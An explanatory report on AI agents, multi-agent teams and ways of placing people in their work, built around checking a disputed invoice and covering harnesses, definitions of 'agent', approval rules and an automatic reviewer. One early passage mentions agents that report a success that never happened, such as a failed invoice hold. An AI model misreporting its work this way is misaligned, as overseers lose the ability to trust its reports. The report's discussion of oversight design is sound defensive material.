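# AI agents, multi-agent teams and human oversight in business workflows

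## Assistants, workflows, agents and teams: how each works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task that a person has set. An action can be as minor as looking up a record or as consequential as paying a supplier. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some run several agents together as a team. Companies also still widely use two simpler arrangements, assistants and workflows. An assistant answers a person's requests and leaves the next step to that person. In a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance and a language model carries out some of them. The practical differences for a company are who chooses the next step, what the software can change in the company's records, and where a person can correct or stop it.

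One small office task, checking an invoice, is enough to compare these arrangements. A supplier sends an invoice for $4,800, but the company's purchase order, the document in which it agreed to buy the goods, is for $4,300. Somebody has to find out why the invoice is $500 higher, then pay it, dispute it or put it on hold. The cause might be a delivery charge, a price rise that a buyer accepted by telephone, a typing error or fraud. An accounts clerk would normally compare the invoice with the order and the record of what arrived at the warehouse, which accountants call three-way matching.

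### Models, tool calls and harnesses

A language model takes text in and gives text out. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The text a model has available when it replies is its context, which may include instructions, the conversation so far and any added documents. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a learned function from a context to an output, so only the context and what the model learned in training can affect the output. If the email in which a buyer accepted a delivery charge is missing from the context, the model cannot take it into account, however capable it is. The maximum size of a context is called the context window, and both input and output text count towards it, as Bolin (2026) explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex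 agent loop*.

A model by itself cannot open a database or send a payment, so programmers use tool calls. They give the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the details it needs, and the model can respond with a structured request to use one, such as looking up order 7731. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything itself. Other code receives the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The request always comes before the action, so software or a person can refuse it before anything runs.

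The code in the gap belongs to the harness, the software around the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four things that every agent harness must have: a loop that alternates between the model's output and the results of its actions, a set of tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Such a control guards against a common failure, in which an agent runs into an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. For example, an agent might write that it has put the $4,800 invoice on hold when the request to the accounting system failed. An instruction to be truthful might not prevent this, but a few lines of ordinary code that look up the invoice's status would catch it.

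The harness can account for a large share of an agent's performance, though it is hard to say exactly how much. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2 percent in one harness and 12 percent in another. Those scores represent one success and six, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. The direction of the difference still fits the argument of *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, that changing the harness can improve results when the model stays the same. The effects of the model and the harness can't always be separated, because developers increasingly train their leading models together with particular harnesses, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). An agent's test score therefore applies to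 the model and harness together, and a company that uses the same model with different software around it may get different results.

### From assistant to workflow

Suppose first that the clerk has only an assistant. The clerk pastes the invoice and the purchase order into a chat window and asks why the totals differ. The model replies that the invoice includes a $500 delivery charge that is not on the order, and drafts an email to the supplier. The assistant cannot change the company's records, so nothing further happens until the clerk acts. This does not guarantee accuracy, because a clerk in a hurry may copy a mistaken figure into the ledger.

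A programmer can give the same model a tool for looking up orders. The clerk then types only the invoice number, the model requests the documents it needs, the harness fetches them, and the model answers with both totals in its context. *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024, calls this an "augmented LLM" (large language model), the building block of every more elaborate system. The clerk still chooses what happens after the answer, but what can happen to the records now depends on the tools. A lookup tool leaves them unchanged. If the programmer adds a tool that releases payments, a single request is enough to send $4,800 to the supplier.

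The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes two properties of an agent. Its action-space is the range of actions open to it, and its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide when and how to act. The two can vary independently. A model that can make one call to a payment tool has very little autonomy but a dangerous action-space. An agent that searches an archive for an hour without permission to change anything has much more autonomy and a much less dangerous action-space. Within the action-space, IMDA also distinguishes reading from writing. That distinction matters most for the invoice, because reading the order costs nothing, while writing to the payment system may cost $500.

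A workflow takes the choice of steps away from the clerk and gives it to a programmer. Schluntz and Zhang drew the distinction that most later discussion starts from. In a workflow, models and tools run through "predefined code paths". In an agent, by contrast, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". For the invoice, a workflow might go like this:

1. Code takes the attachment from an incoming email and calls a model to extract the supplier, the order number and the total.
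2. Code looks up the order and subtracts $4,300 from $4,800.
3. Code compares the difference with a tolerance of, say, 2 percent, which is $86 on this order.
4. Because $500 is well above the tolerance, code marks the invoice as on hold, calls the model again for a short summary of the mismatch, and places the case in a clerk's queue.

The model reads and drafts text but doesn't choose the next step, and the only change to the records is the hold that the programmer wrote into step 4. A manager can therefore predict where every invoice with a large mismatch will end up and assign a person there. But the workflow is rigid. It never searches the company's email, so if a buyer did accept the delivery charge in writing, the clerk will have to find that out.

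Programmers can let a model influence the path of a workflow without giving it full control. In routing, one of the patterns in Anthropic's guide, a model sorts each case into one of several branches, such as delivery charges or price rises, but cannot create a new branch. In another pattern, called orchestrator-workers, one model decides how to divide the task and hands the parts to other models. Schluntz and Zhang list this as a workflow even though nobody fixes the parts in advance, so their distinction between workflows and agents was unclear in places from the start, and people in the field still dispute it. They advised starting with the simplest arrangement that works, preferring workflows for well-defined tasks, and keeping agents for problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps.

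### The agent loop

In an agent, the model decides at each step which tool to use next and when to stop. Bolin describes the cycle for Codex, and the same cycle would work in an accounts department. The harness combines the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

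Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, express the cycle in three short equations. At step t, with a for the action, o for the observation and h for the history:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here π is the rule that turns a history into an action, which in practice is the language model. E is the environment, which for an accounts department means the ledger, the mail system and anything else the tools can access. The sign ⊕ means that the harness appends the new action and its result to the history. The starting history h₀ contains the task. An agent given the disputed invoice and told to resolve the mismatch might proceed as follows.

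| Step | Action (a) | Observation (o) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | $4,800, order 7731, includes delivery at $500 |
| 2 | Look up order 7731 | $4,300, no delivery line |
| 3 | Look up the warehouse receipt | All the goods arrived |
| 4 | Search email with the supplier | Supplier announced a delivery charge; no reply on file |
| 5 | Send the buyer a question | Buyer never agreed to the charge |
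| 6 | Put the invoice on hold | Status is now "on hold" |

After step 6, the model writes a closing message that explains the hold and recommends a dispute, and the loop ends. Nobody set this order in advance. The agent takes step 4 because of the delivery line it found in step 1, and a different line on the invoice might have led it to search a price list instead. The agent finds the email that the workflow would have missed. But it could also have stopped at step 4, mistaken the supplier's announcement for an agreement and, if it had a payment tool, released the full $4,800.

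The notation makes the observation depend only on the action, but in office work the answer to a lookup also depends on the state of the records at that moment, and the agent's earlier actions may have changed that state. For example, a lookup of the invoice's status gives one answer before step 6 and another after it. When an agent goes wrong, somebody may therefore have to undo its actions as well as correct its text.

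Under the third equation, each call to the model carries the whole history, so later calls process more text than earlier ones. Suppose the task and instructions take 2,000 tokens and every step adds 500. Ten calls then process 42,500 input tokens, and twenty calls process 135,000, more than three times as many for twice the calls. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the text makes computing effort grow roughly linearly, but the text still fills the context window.

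When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses replace the older history with a summary. *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, warns that specific instructions from early in a session may not survive this, so an agent may lose a clerk's instruction from two hours ago to "hold anything above the order total". Anthropic advises programmers to keep lasting rules in a file whose contents go into every request. For payments, it is safer to have the harness block the payment tool whenever the invoice exceeds the order, because that rule works whatever the context contains.

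Programmers can also cap the number of rounds or the money an agent spends. Anthropic's toolkit sets neither cap by default. A cap prevents runaway costs, but it can also stop the agent partway through a task. With a limit of five rounds, the agent above would stop after the buyer had answered but before anyone had put the invoice on hold.

Commercial products often combine an agent's discretion with fixed limits. Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of its accounting software Business Central, reads invoices that arrive by email and prepares draft invoices. Microsoft says the preview version combines data from documents and screens to work out the steps of each task, though the customer can select which stages of the process to include. The agent cannot post the drafts, which would enter them in the accounts, and it stops for help when it cannot identify the supplier. It works under its own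 user identity, so an auditor can tell its changes from those of the staff. For invoices that do not match, Microsoft outlines another agent that flags the discrepancy, follows up with the responsible manager if it persists, and recommends that the company approve, dispute or escalate. In that design, a person would receive a recommendation about the $500.

### People in the loop and on the loop

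"Human in the loop" means that a person must act before the system can continue. "Human on the loop" means that the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. Some scholars use "human in the loop" more loosely. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses it to cover oversight, intervention and collaboration in automated decision-making generally.

In the equations, a human in the loop stands between a and E. When the model requests a payment of $4,800, the harness holds the request, and nothing reaches the bank until the clerk approves it. A refusal does not end the loop. In Anthropic's toolkit, the harness returns a rejection message as the result of the tool call. That message becomes the observation o, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A clerk who turns down $4,800 may next see a request to pay $4,300,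 which may be sensible but needs a new decision. To stop the agent altogether, the clerk has to end the session or withdraw the payment tool.

A human on the loop watches the agent's actions and observations as they accumulate and can add an instruction to the history or stop the loop. Whether this amounts to control depends on whether the person has time to intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical one. If the company sends its payments in a nightly batch, a clerk who checks the screen in the afternoon can still remove the invoice. If it sends them instantly, the clerk can only see what happened and request a refund.

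An assistant always has a person in the loop, because it can do nothing further until someone acts. With a workflow or an agent, someone has to decide where it stops for a person, and companies have many ways to choose which actions wait for approval.

### Teams and their four layouts

A multi-agent system, or team, consists of two or more agents that share a task and exchange messages or results. Kim and colleagues describe any agent system by four components: the set of agents A, their shared environment E, the pattern of communication C, and a policy Ω for directing the work and combining the results. If A contains only one agent, it is a single-agent system. They compare four layouts, which differ in which agents can communicate with each other and how their results are combined.

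In the independent layout, several agents work in parallel without communicating and pass their results to an aggregator. One agent might compare the prices on the invoice with those on the order, a second might check deliveries, and a third might search the email. The aggregator, as Kim and colleagues define it, only joins the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. If the first agent recommends a dispute and the third recommends payment, the clerk receives both recommendations in one document and has to notice the conflict. The researchers chose this bare version to isolate the effect of parallel work. Other designers add a vote, and Anthropic lists voting among its workflow patterns.

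In the centralized layout, an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents, checks their results and combines them, over several rounds if necessary. If the orchestrator reads that the supplier announced a delivery charge, it can send the email agent back to find out whether anyone accepted the charge. The subagents never communicate with each other. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a shorter account by two of the same researchers, compares the layout to a hub and its spokes.

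Agents in the decentralized layout have no orchestrator. Each exchanges conclusions with all the others over several rounds until they reach a consensus. The price agent might first classify the $500 as an overcharge, then revise that conclusion after reading the email agent's report of an announced delivery fee. The other agents might then revise theirs in response. The hybrid layout keeps an orchestrator but also lets some subagents communicate directly, so the delivery agent can query the email agent about a date without going through the orchestrator.

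Kim and colleagues also give formulas for the order of magnitude of the work in each layout, leaving out constant factors. In the table, n is the number of agents that do the work, k the maximum number of steps for each, r the number of orchestrator rounds, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of direct exchange between peers.

| Layout | Channels | How one result emerges | Model calls, in order of magnitude |
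|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | The agent's own final message | k |
| Independent | Each agent to the aggregator | Aggregator joins the outputs | nk + 1 |
| Centralized | Orchestrator to each subagent | Orchestrator checks and combines | rnk + r |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | Consensus after debate | dnk + 1 |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator to each subagent, and some peers | Orchestrator combines, with peer exchange | rnk + r + p |

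With three agents, ten steps each and two rounds, the single agent makes about 10 calls, the independent team about 31 and the other layouts just over 60. Allowing each member fewer steps reduces the number of calls but also limits how much each member can do. Whether a team is worth the extra calls has to be tested, and the answer varies greatly with the task.

Kim and colleagues classify an agent that reviews its own work as a single-agent system, even if the review has its own instruction, because all the perceiving, planning and acting takes place in one sequential loop under one instance of the model. Suppose the agent rereads its findings and corrects a mistake before it closes the invoice case. The review is part of the same history h, so if the agent misread $4,300 as $4,800 at step 2, the review starts from text that contains the misreading. Under the paper's definition, a second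 agent must have its own decision loop, with its own history, but it can run on the same model.

A separate history has drawbacks too. A subagent in Anthropic's toolkit starts a fresh conversation without the main agent's exchanges in its context, and returns only its final response. This saves space in the main agent's context, but the main agent doesn't see anything the subagent leaves out unless it asks again. For example, an email agent might report "supplier announced a $500 delivery charge on 3 March" without mentioning that nobody replied. The report would be true but could lead to a wrong payment. Kim and colleagues regard this compression of context into messages as an unavoidable drawback of teams, which they weigh against the benefit of exploring several lines at once.

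The layouts also affect how easily a person can follow the work. A clerk who wants to know why a centralized team recommended payment can start with the orchestrator, through which every result passes. A decentralized team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels, or three for three agents and fifteen for six, and the decisive message may be in any of them. Whatever the layout, the company chooses separately which agents can change the records. In any of the four layouts, it can give all the agents tools for reading but only one the tool that releases payments, so that the clerk has a single place to hold the $4,800.

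## Why definitions of "agent" and "agentic AI" disagree

Researchers, vendors and regulators disagree about which of the invoice systems are agents. Almost all of them would call software an agent if it chooses its own steps and then puts the invoice on hold. They disagree about the workflow, about an agent that can only look things up, and about what to call a team. Much of the disagreement arises because they use the definitions for different purposes. Someone matching a design to a task needs a different dividing line from someone deciding how closely a person should supervise the result.

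### One agent or a team

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, reserve "AI agent" for a single system that uses tools to carry out a well-defined task. They use "agentic AI" for several specialized agents that divide a goal among themselves and coordinate their work. For example, a smart thermostat that keeps a chosen temperature is an AI agent, while a house in which separate agents track the weather, energy prices and the family's schedule, and adjust to one another, is agentic AI. Sapkota and colleagues draw this distinction to prevent mismatched designs, such as a team built for a job that one agent could do, or a single agent used for a job that needs coordination. They add that the two kinds of system need different benchmarks and safety protocols.

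The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, makes nearly the same distinction. In its paper *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents, but also longer tasks, less predictable environments and little human supervision. These additions make the definition harder to apply because they can vary independently of the number of agents. For example, a team of three agents can finish a price check in a minute, while a single agent can spend a week pursuing a disputed invoice.

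Other writers use "agentic AI" to cover both single agents and teams. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article on the website of the French data protection authority, compares official definitions and finds both usages. The EU's data protection supervisor uses the term for teams, while the French advisory body CIANum gives one definition for both single agents and teams and recommends calling it "agentic AI". Darous also says the Spanish data protection authority uses the term for teams, although its wording, "one or more agents", includes single agents. The broader usage makes sense for a regulator concerned with software that acts on people's data, since a single agent can do that too.

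### Old terms and new ones

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that the field needed no new term because what vendors now call agentic AI is either an intelligent agent or a multi-agent system, names researchers have used for decades. An IBM article describes agentic AI as the framework and AI agents as its building blocks, using the example of a house with agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Botti replies that this is simply a multi-agent system. Botti worries that developers who know only the new vocabulary may miss earlier work on how agents negotiate, share tasks and establish trust, and then solve the same problems again. Botti does accept that language models gave agents a new ability to interpret open-ended instructions, whereas many older agents chose from a fixed library of plans.

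The older criteria come from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*. They described a "weak" notion of an agent, which they considered relatively uncontentious, as a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
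- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as well as responding to events.

The invoice agent meets all four fairly easily. It works through its steps without the clerk, sends the buyer a question, changes course when it finds the delivery line, and searches the email because it has a mismatch to resolve. The assistant waits for the clerk after every answer, so it fails on autonomy and pro-activeness. The workflow is harder to classify because it runs by itself and reacts to each incoming email, but subtracting $4,300 from $4,800 shows little, if any, initiative.

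Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion of an agent, in which researchers design or describe the system in human terms such as belief and intention. They acknowledged that almost anything can be described this way. One of their examples, from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, is a light switch, which a person could coherently treat as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it. This description fits the switch's behavior but adds nothing for anyone who knows how switches work.

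Botti writes that the field has long had clear definitions. But Wooldridge and Jennings themselves reported that "agent" had no universally accepted definition, despite attempts to write one, and warned that it might become a "noise" term. Returning to the old vocabulary would remove a redundant name for teams but would not settle whether the workflow is an agent.

### A minimal definition and a demanding one

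In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) defines an agent as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The definition is this broad because Weber wants one vocabulary for chat products, workflows and coding agents, which requires a unit that occurs in all of them. The important differences between these applications are then how their agents connect, where the user can intervene, how many agent calls a task takes, and which tools the agents have.

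Under this definition, the invoice workflow contains two agents because it calls a model twice, once to extract the details and once to summarize the mismatch. The system that investigates the dispute in a loop is one agent, however many steps it takes. A company that counted agents this way would report more of them for its rigid system than for its flexible one.

Bent (2025) takes the opposite approach in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Bent cites two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agents" in the title. One connected language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents by trial and error to play hide and seek and find treasure. Bent argues that when one word covers both, researchers cannot compare results or tell which benchmarks apply, and policymakers may base rules on a definition that is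 already obsolete.

Bent's replacement has three minimum requirements. An agent must make lasting, observable changes to its environment. It must pursue goals by planning over several steps, adapting them to circumstances. It must also keep a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. Systems that meet all three then receive a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to use memory to operate consistently over time. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent with low grades on most dimensions, while a simple chatbot does not qualify as an agent.

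The workflow fails Bent's test because it changes a record but plans nothing. An agent with only lookup tools also fails, because it plans but doesn't change the company's records. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the implementation. Bent also applies the requirements inconsistently. Static expert systems are excluded partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner passes even though it cannot improve with experience either. A year later, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no widely accepted definition.

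### Grading autonomy by the user's role

A scale avoids some of the argument, because nobody has to decide where agents begin. Engineers have used such scales for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment at a distance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role:

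1. **Operator:** the clerk directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the clerk and the agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the clerk can take over any of them.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks for the clerk's knowledge and preferences, such as whether this supplier usually charges for delivery.
4. **Approver:** the agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
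5. **Observer:** the clerk can read a log and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on an agent's tools, much as IMDA separates autonomy from action-space.

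In a team, the "user" may be another agent. A subagent that keeps consulting its orchestrator is at level 3 relative to the orchestrator, while the clerk may only observe both. A level therefore means little until somebody specifies whose involvement it measures.

### The invoice systems under each definition

In the table, the team has an orchestrator, and the last two systems can both put an invoice on hold.

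| Definition | Assistant | Workflow | Agent, lookup only | Agent that can place a hold | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Not an agent | Doubtful | Agent | Agent | Several agents |
| Sapkota and colleagues | Neither term | Neither term | AI agent | AI agent | Agentic AI |
| "Agentic AI" as umbrella | Outside | Disputed | Agentic AI | Agentic AI | Agentic AI |
| Weber | One agent | Two agents | One agent | One agent | Several agents |
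| Bent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent, if it keeps state | Agent, if it keeps state |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | About level 4 | Any level | Any level | Any level |

The workflow sits at roughly level 4 on the autonomy scale, which is perhaps the least expected entry because the model inside it never chooses a step. It fits that level because it runs without the clerk until it puts a mismatched invoice in the queue. A high level shows that people are absent from most of the work, but it is no evidence that the software is sophisticated.

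### What turns on the choice

The word "agent" on a product guarantees a buyer little. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and a vendor could fairly describe the invoice workflow in those words. Anthropic's definition excludes the workflow because code directs it. Labels still give buyers some information. Weber examined 22 systems and found that "copilot" usually meant a product in which the model selects single actions and the user confirms or corrects each result. The newer label "agent" was used for products that follow plans of several steps and show the user only the outcome. Weber worked alone in classifying the systems and relied heavily on vendors' descriptions, so the pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds, a company that upgrades from a copilot to an agent may unintentionally give up the user's check on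 each step.

Definitions also determine what a study counts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with 95 candidate products and documented 30. To be included, a product had to have at least level 2 autonomy, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and be general enough to handle related tasks. The index excluded products built for a single domain, so an agent that handles only invoices would not appear however autonomous it was. Yet 13 of the 30 entries are business platforms, typically workflow builders with agentic steps. The index reports that only four of the 30 products came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, but this finding applies to prominent general-purpose products and cannot be extended to accounting software.

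Survey results also depend on how "agent" is defined. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62 percent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with AI agents. A company that runs only the invoice workflow would count toward that 62 percent under Weber's definition but not under Anthropic's.

The choice of definition also affects safeguards. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction between AI agents and agentic AI, and concludes that multi-agent teams need explanations of the whole system, including how agents coordinate and how errors compound. This makes sense for teams, but a company that focuses only on them could overlook a single agent with a payment tool. The ARC framework requires stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy, but an agent's level does not show whether it can release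 payments or only read purchase orders, so the company also has to know which tools the agent has. The company's legal duties depend on categories in legislation, which may not match any of these definitions.

### What an inspector can check

Someone with access to the code and settings can check several of these distinctions. The list of tools and permissions shows whether a system can change records. The harness shows whether code or the model selects the next step, and whether there is one decision loop or several. Weber's count of agent calls is also a useful test, because the code in the invoice workflow fixes the maximum number of calls in advance, whereas in an agent the model's output determines how long the loop runs.

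To judge whether a system is pro-active, has adaptive goals or is general, an inspector has to watch it handle varied cases, and two competent inspectors may disagree. Belief and intention are harder still to judge, because even a light switch can be described as having them.

A system's autonomy level depends on both its settings and how people use it. The settings show where the system must stop for approval, but Feng and colleagues argue that code alone cannot capture how the user and the agent interact. Customers also change the settings. According to MIT's website *The AI Agent Index* (2025), business platforms operate at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once it is running, so a single level for the product would miss this difference.

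Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5, the highest. If not, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent reaches the target, and the help it needed determines its level. This test partly measures competence, which their own definition keeps separate from autonomy. An agent that pays invoices wrongly without ever consulting anyone would miss level 5 because of its mistakes, although its developer designed it to act alone. For a company, that agent is more worrying than one that reaches level 5. A reviewer could find the problem by reading a log of what the agent did before anyone intervened, but would need to check the log again whenever the company adds a tool or removes an approval.

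## Ways to place a person in an agent's work

A company that lets an agent handle disputed invoices has to decide which of the agent's actions should wait for a person's approval. IMDA asks for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Fintech News Singapore, a trade publication, uses payments as its example in a report on IMDA's framework. The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the action affects anyone outside the company.

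| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Likely cost of a mistake | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order, the receipt or an email | Nothing to reverse | Almost none | None |
| Put the invoice on hold | Yes, at any time | Perhaps a late fee | Supplier waits for its money |
| Send the buyer a question | No | A colleague's time | None |
| Email the supplier to dispute the charge | No | Some goodwill | Supplier gets a mistaken complaint |
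| Pay $4,800 | Only if the supplier or the bank cooperates | $500, or all of it in a fraud | Supplier, or a fraudster, gets the money |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Every payment until somebody notices | Supplier goes unpaid |

These properties can conflict. A question to the buyer is irreversible but harmless, while a change of bank details is easy to undo but may misdirect several payments first. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, sets the level of approval by type of action. An agent may read records freely, one person approves each low-risk change, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Under this scheme, someone would have to approve even a hold, which seems excessive when a clerk can lift it in seconds. The guide warns that sending every action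 to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals.

### Approving a plan

A person can review an agent's plan before the agent changes anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a plan mode in which the agent reads files and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves it. According to Anthropic, the user can let the agent carry out the plan, approve it but check each edit, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor.

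For the invoice, the plan might be to compare the documents, search the email, ask the buyer, and then either pay or place a hold. The clerk can strike out "pay" before the work begins. But the agent writes the plan before it has searched the email or heard from the buyer. If the clerk approves "pay if the buyer agreed to the charge", the agent still has to judge whether a vague reply from the buyer counts as agreement. Plan approval therefore works well for the lookups and the hold, but the payment needs a separate decision after the agent has gathered the facts.

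### Approving an action, or taking it back to edit

AWS offers developers two ways to get that decision. Its *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) explains both with an assistant that books employees' time off. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before any function the developer has selected, and the employee sees the function and its details with Confirm and Reject buttons. In the example, the agent checks the employee's leave balance without asking but needs confirmation to book, change or cancel leave.

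With return of control, the agent prepares the action but does not carry it out. It hands the details back to the application, which can show them to the employee in an editable form. The employee in the example notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form, and the application makes the booking. Similarly, a clerk could change a payment of $4,800 to $4,300 and pay that, whereas user confirmation would only let the clerk accept or refuse the original amount.

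If a person edits a request, the agent's check no longer covers it, because the agent checked only the original details. AWS gives the example of an employee with five days of leave who changes a request from three days to 100. The agent had checked only the three days against the employee's balance, so the application has to catch the 100. Similarly, if the clerk types $43,000 by mistake, the accounting system needs its own check against the order.

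With either method, the application has to handle the case where the person does nothing. AWS advises developers to set a time limit, pass the request to a second reviewer when time runs out, and finally fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking suits a disputed invoice but is less safe for an undisputed one that falls due while the only approver is on holiday.

The content of the request matters as well. AWS counts it as a mistake to show a reviewer only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. A clerk who reads only "Pay $4,800?" has little information to judge the payment, but can make an informed decision if the request also shows that the order was for $4,300 and that nobody accepted the delivery charge.

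### Standing rules and limits on access

Standing rules let a person decide in advance what an agent may do. Claude Code has rules to allow an action, ask a person about it, or deny it. According to Anthropic, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. If an accounts department used the same order, a rule against paying more than the order total would stop the $4,800 payment even if another rule allowed payments to that supplier. The clerk sees a prompt only when an ask rule applies, and the rules stay in force until somebody changes them.

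People often create such rules in passing. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, it may offer the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which turns one approval into a permanent rule for similar commands. AWS recommends tying each lasting approval to a specific operation, making it easy to revoke, and either excluding high-risk operations or asking again at intervals. For example, a clerk might reasonably approve a supplier's $90 monthly subscription for the coming year, but approving every future payment to that supplier would have let the delivery charge through.

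Limits on access go further, because they take away the agent's means to act. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access and inside a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that typically confines the agent to the current project. An accounts department can get a similar effect by giving the agent a read-only login to the ledger and no payment tool. These limits work without anyone answering a prompt or noticing a mistake, but they also block legitimate work, and somebody has to reconfigure them for each new capability. An agent that investigates price differences has no need to change suppliers' bank details, so that access is a good one to withhold.

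### Reviewing the work afterwards

In a review after the fact, a person inspects the result once the agent has finished. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode works this way for files in the project folder, where programmers can compare versions and restore an old one. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy, the changes stand, whereas an unanswered request for approval leaves everything as it was.

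A clerk could safely review holds this way every afternoon, but could review payments this way only if they waited for a nightly batch. Software can make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that rolls back a command when the approver blocks it, then sends the agent the reason. An accounting system could likewise roll back a draft entry, but not an email that the supplier had already read.

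### An automatic reviewer

All these designs except access limits depend on somebody's attention, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, wears that attention down. Developers have responded with automatic reviewers, models that answer the routine prompts in a person's place. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in March 2026, called auto mode, and has since made it the starting mode for interactive sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

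1. The harness lets harmless actions through by rule, including file searches and edits inside the project folder. It sets aside any rule of the user's that would let the agent run arbitrary code unreviewed.
2. A second model checks everything else, including commands, web requests and the start of any subagent. This fast filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
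3. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This slower check releases most of the harmless actions that the filter caught.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer way and to respect the boundary.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness pauses auto mode and asks the user.

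The last step requires a user to be present. When Anthropic launched auto mode, the harness ended an unattended run at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent continues with its other work and nobody is prompted. A company that runs agents overnight has to set up its own alert.

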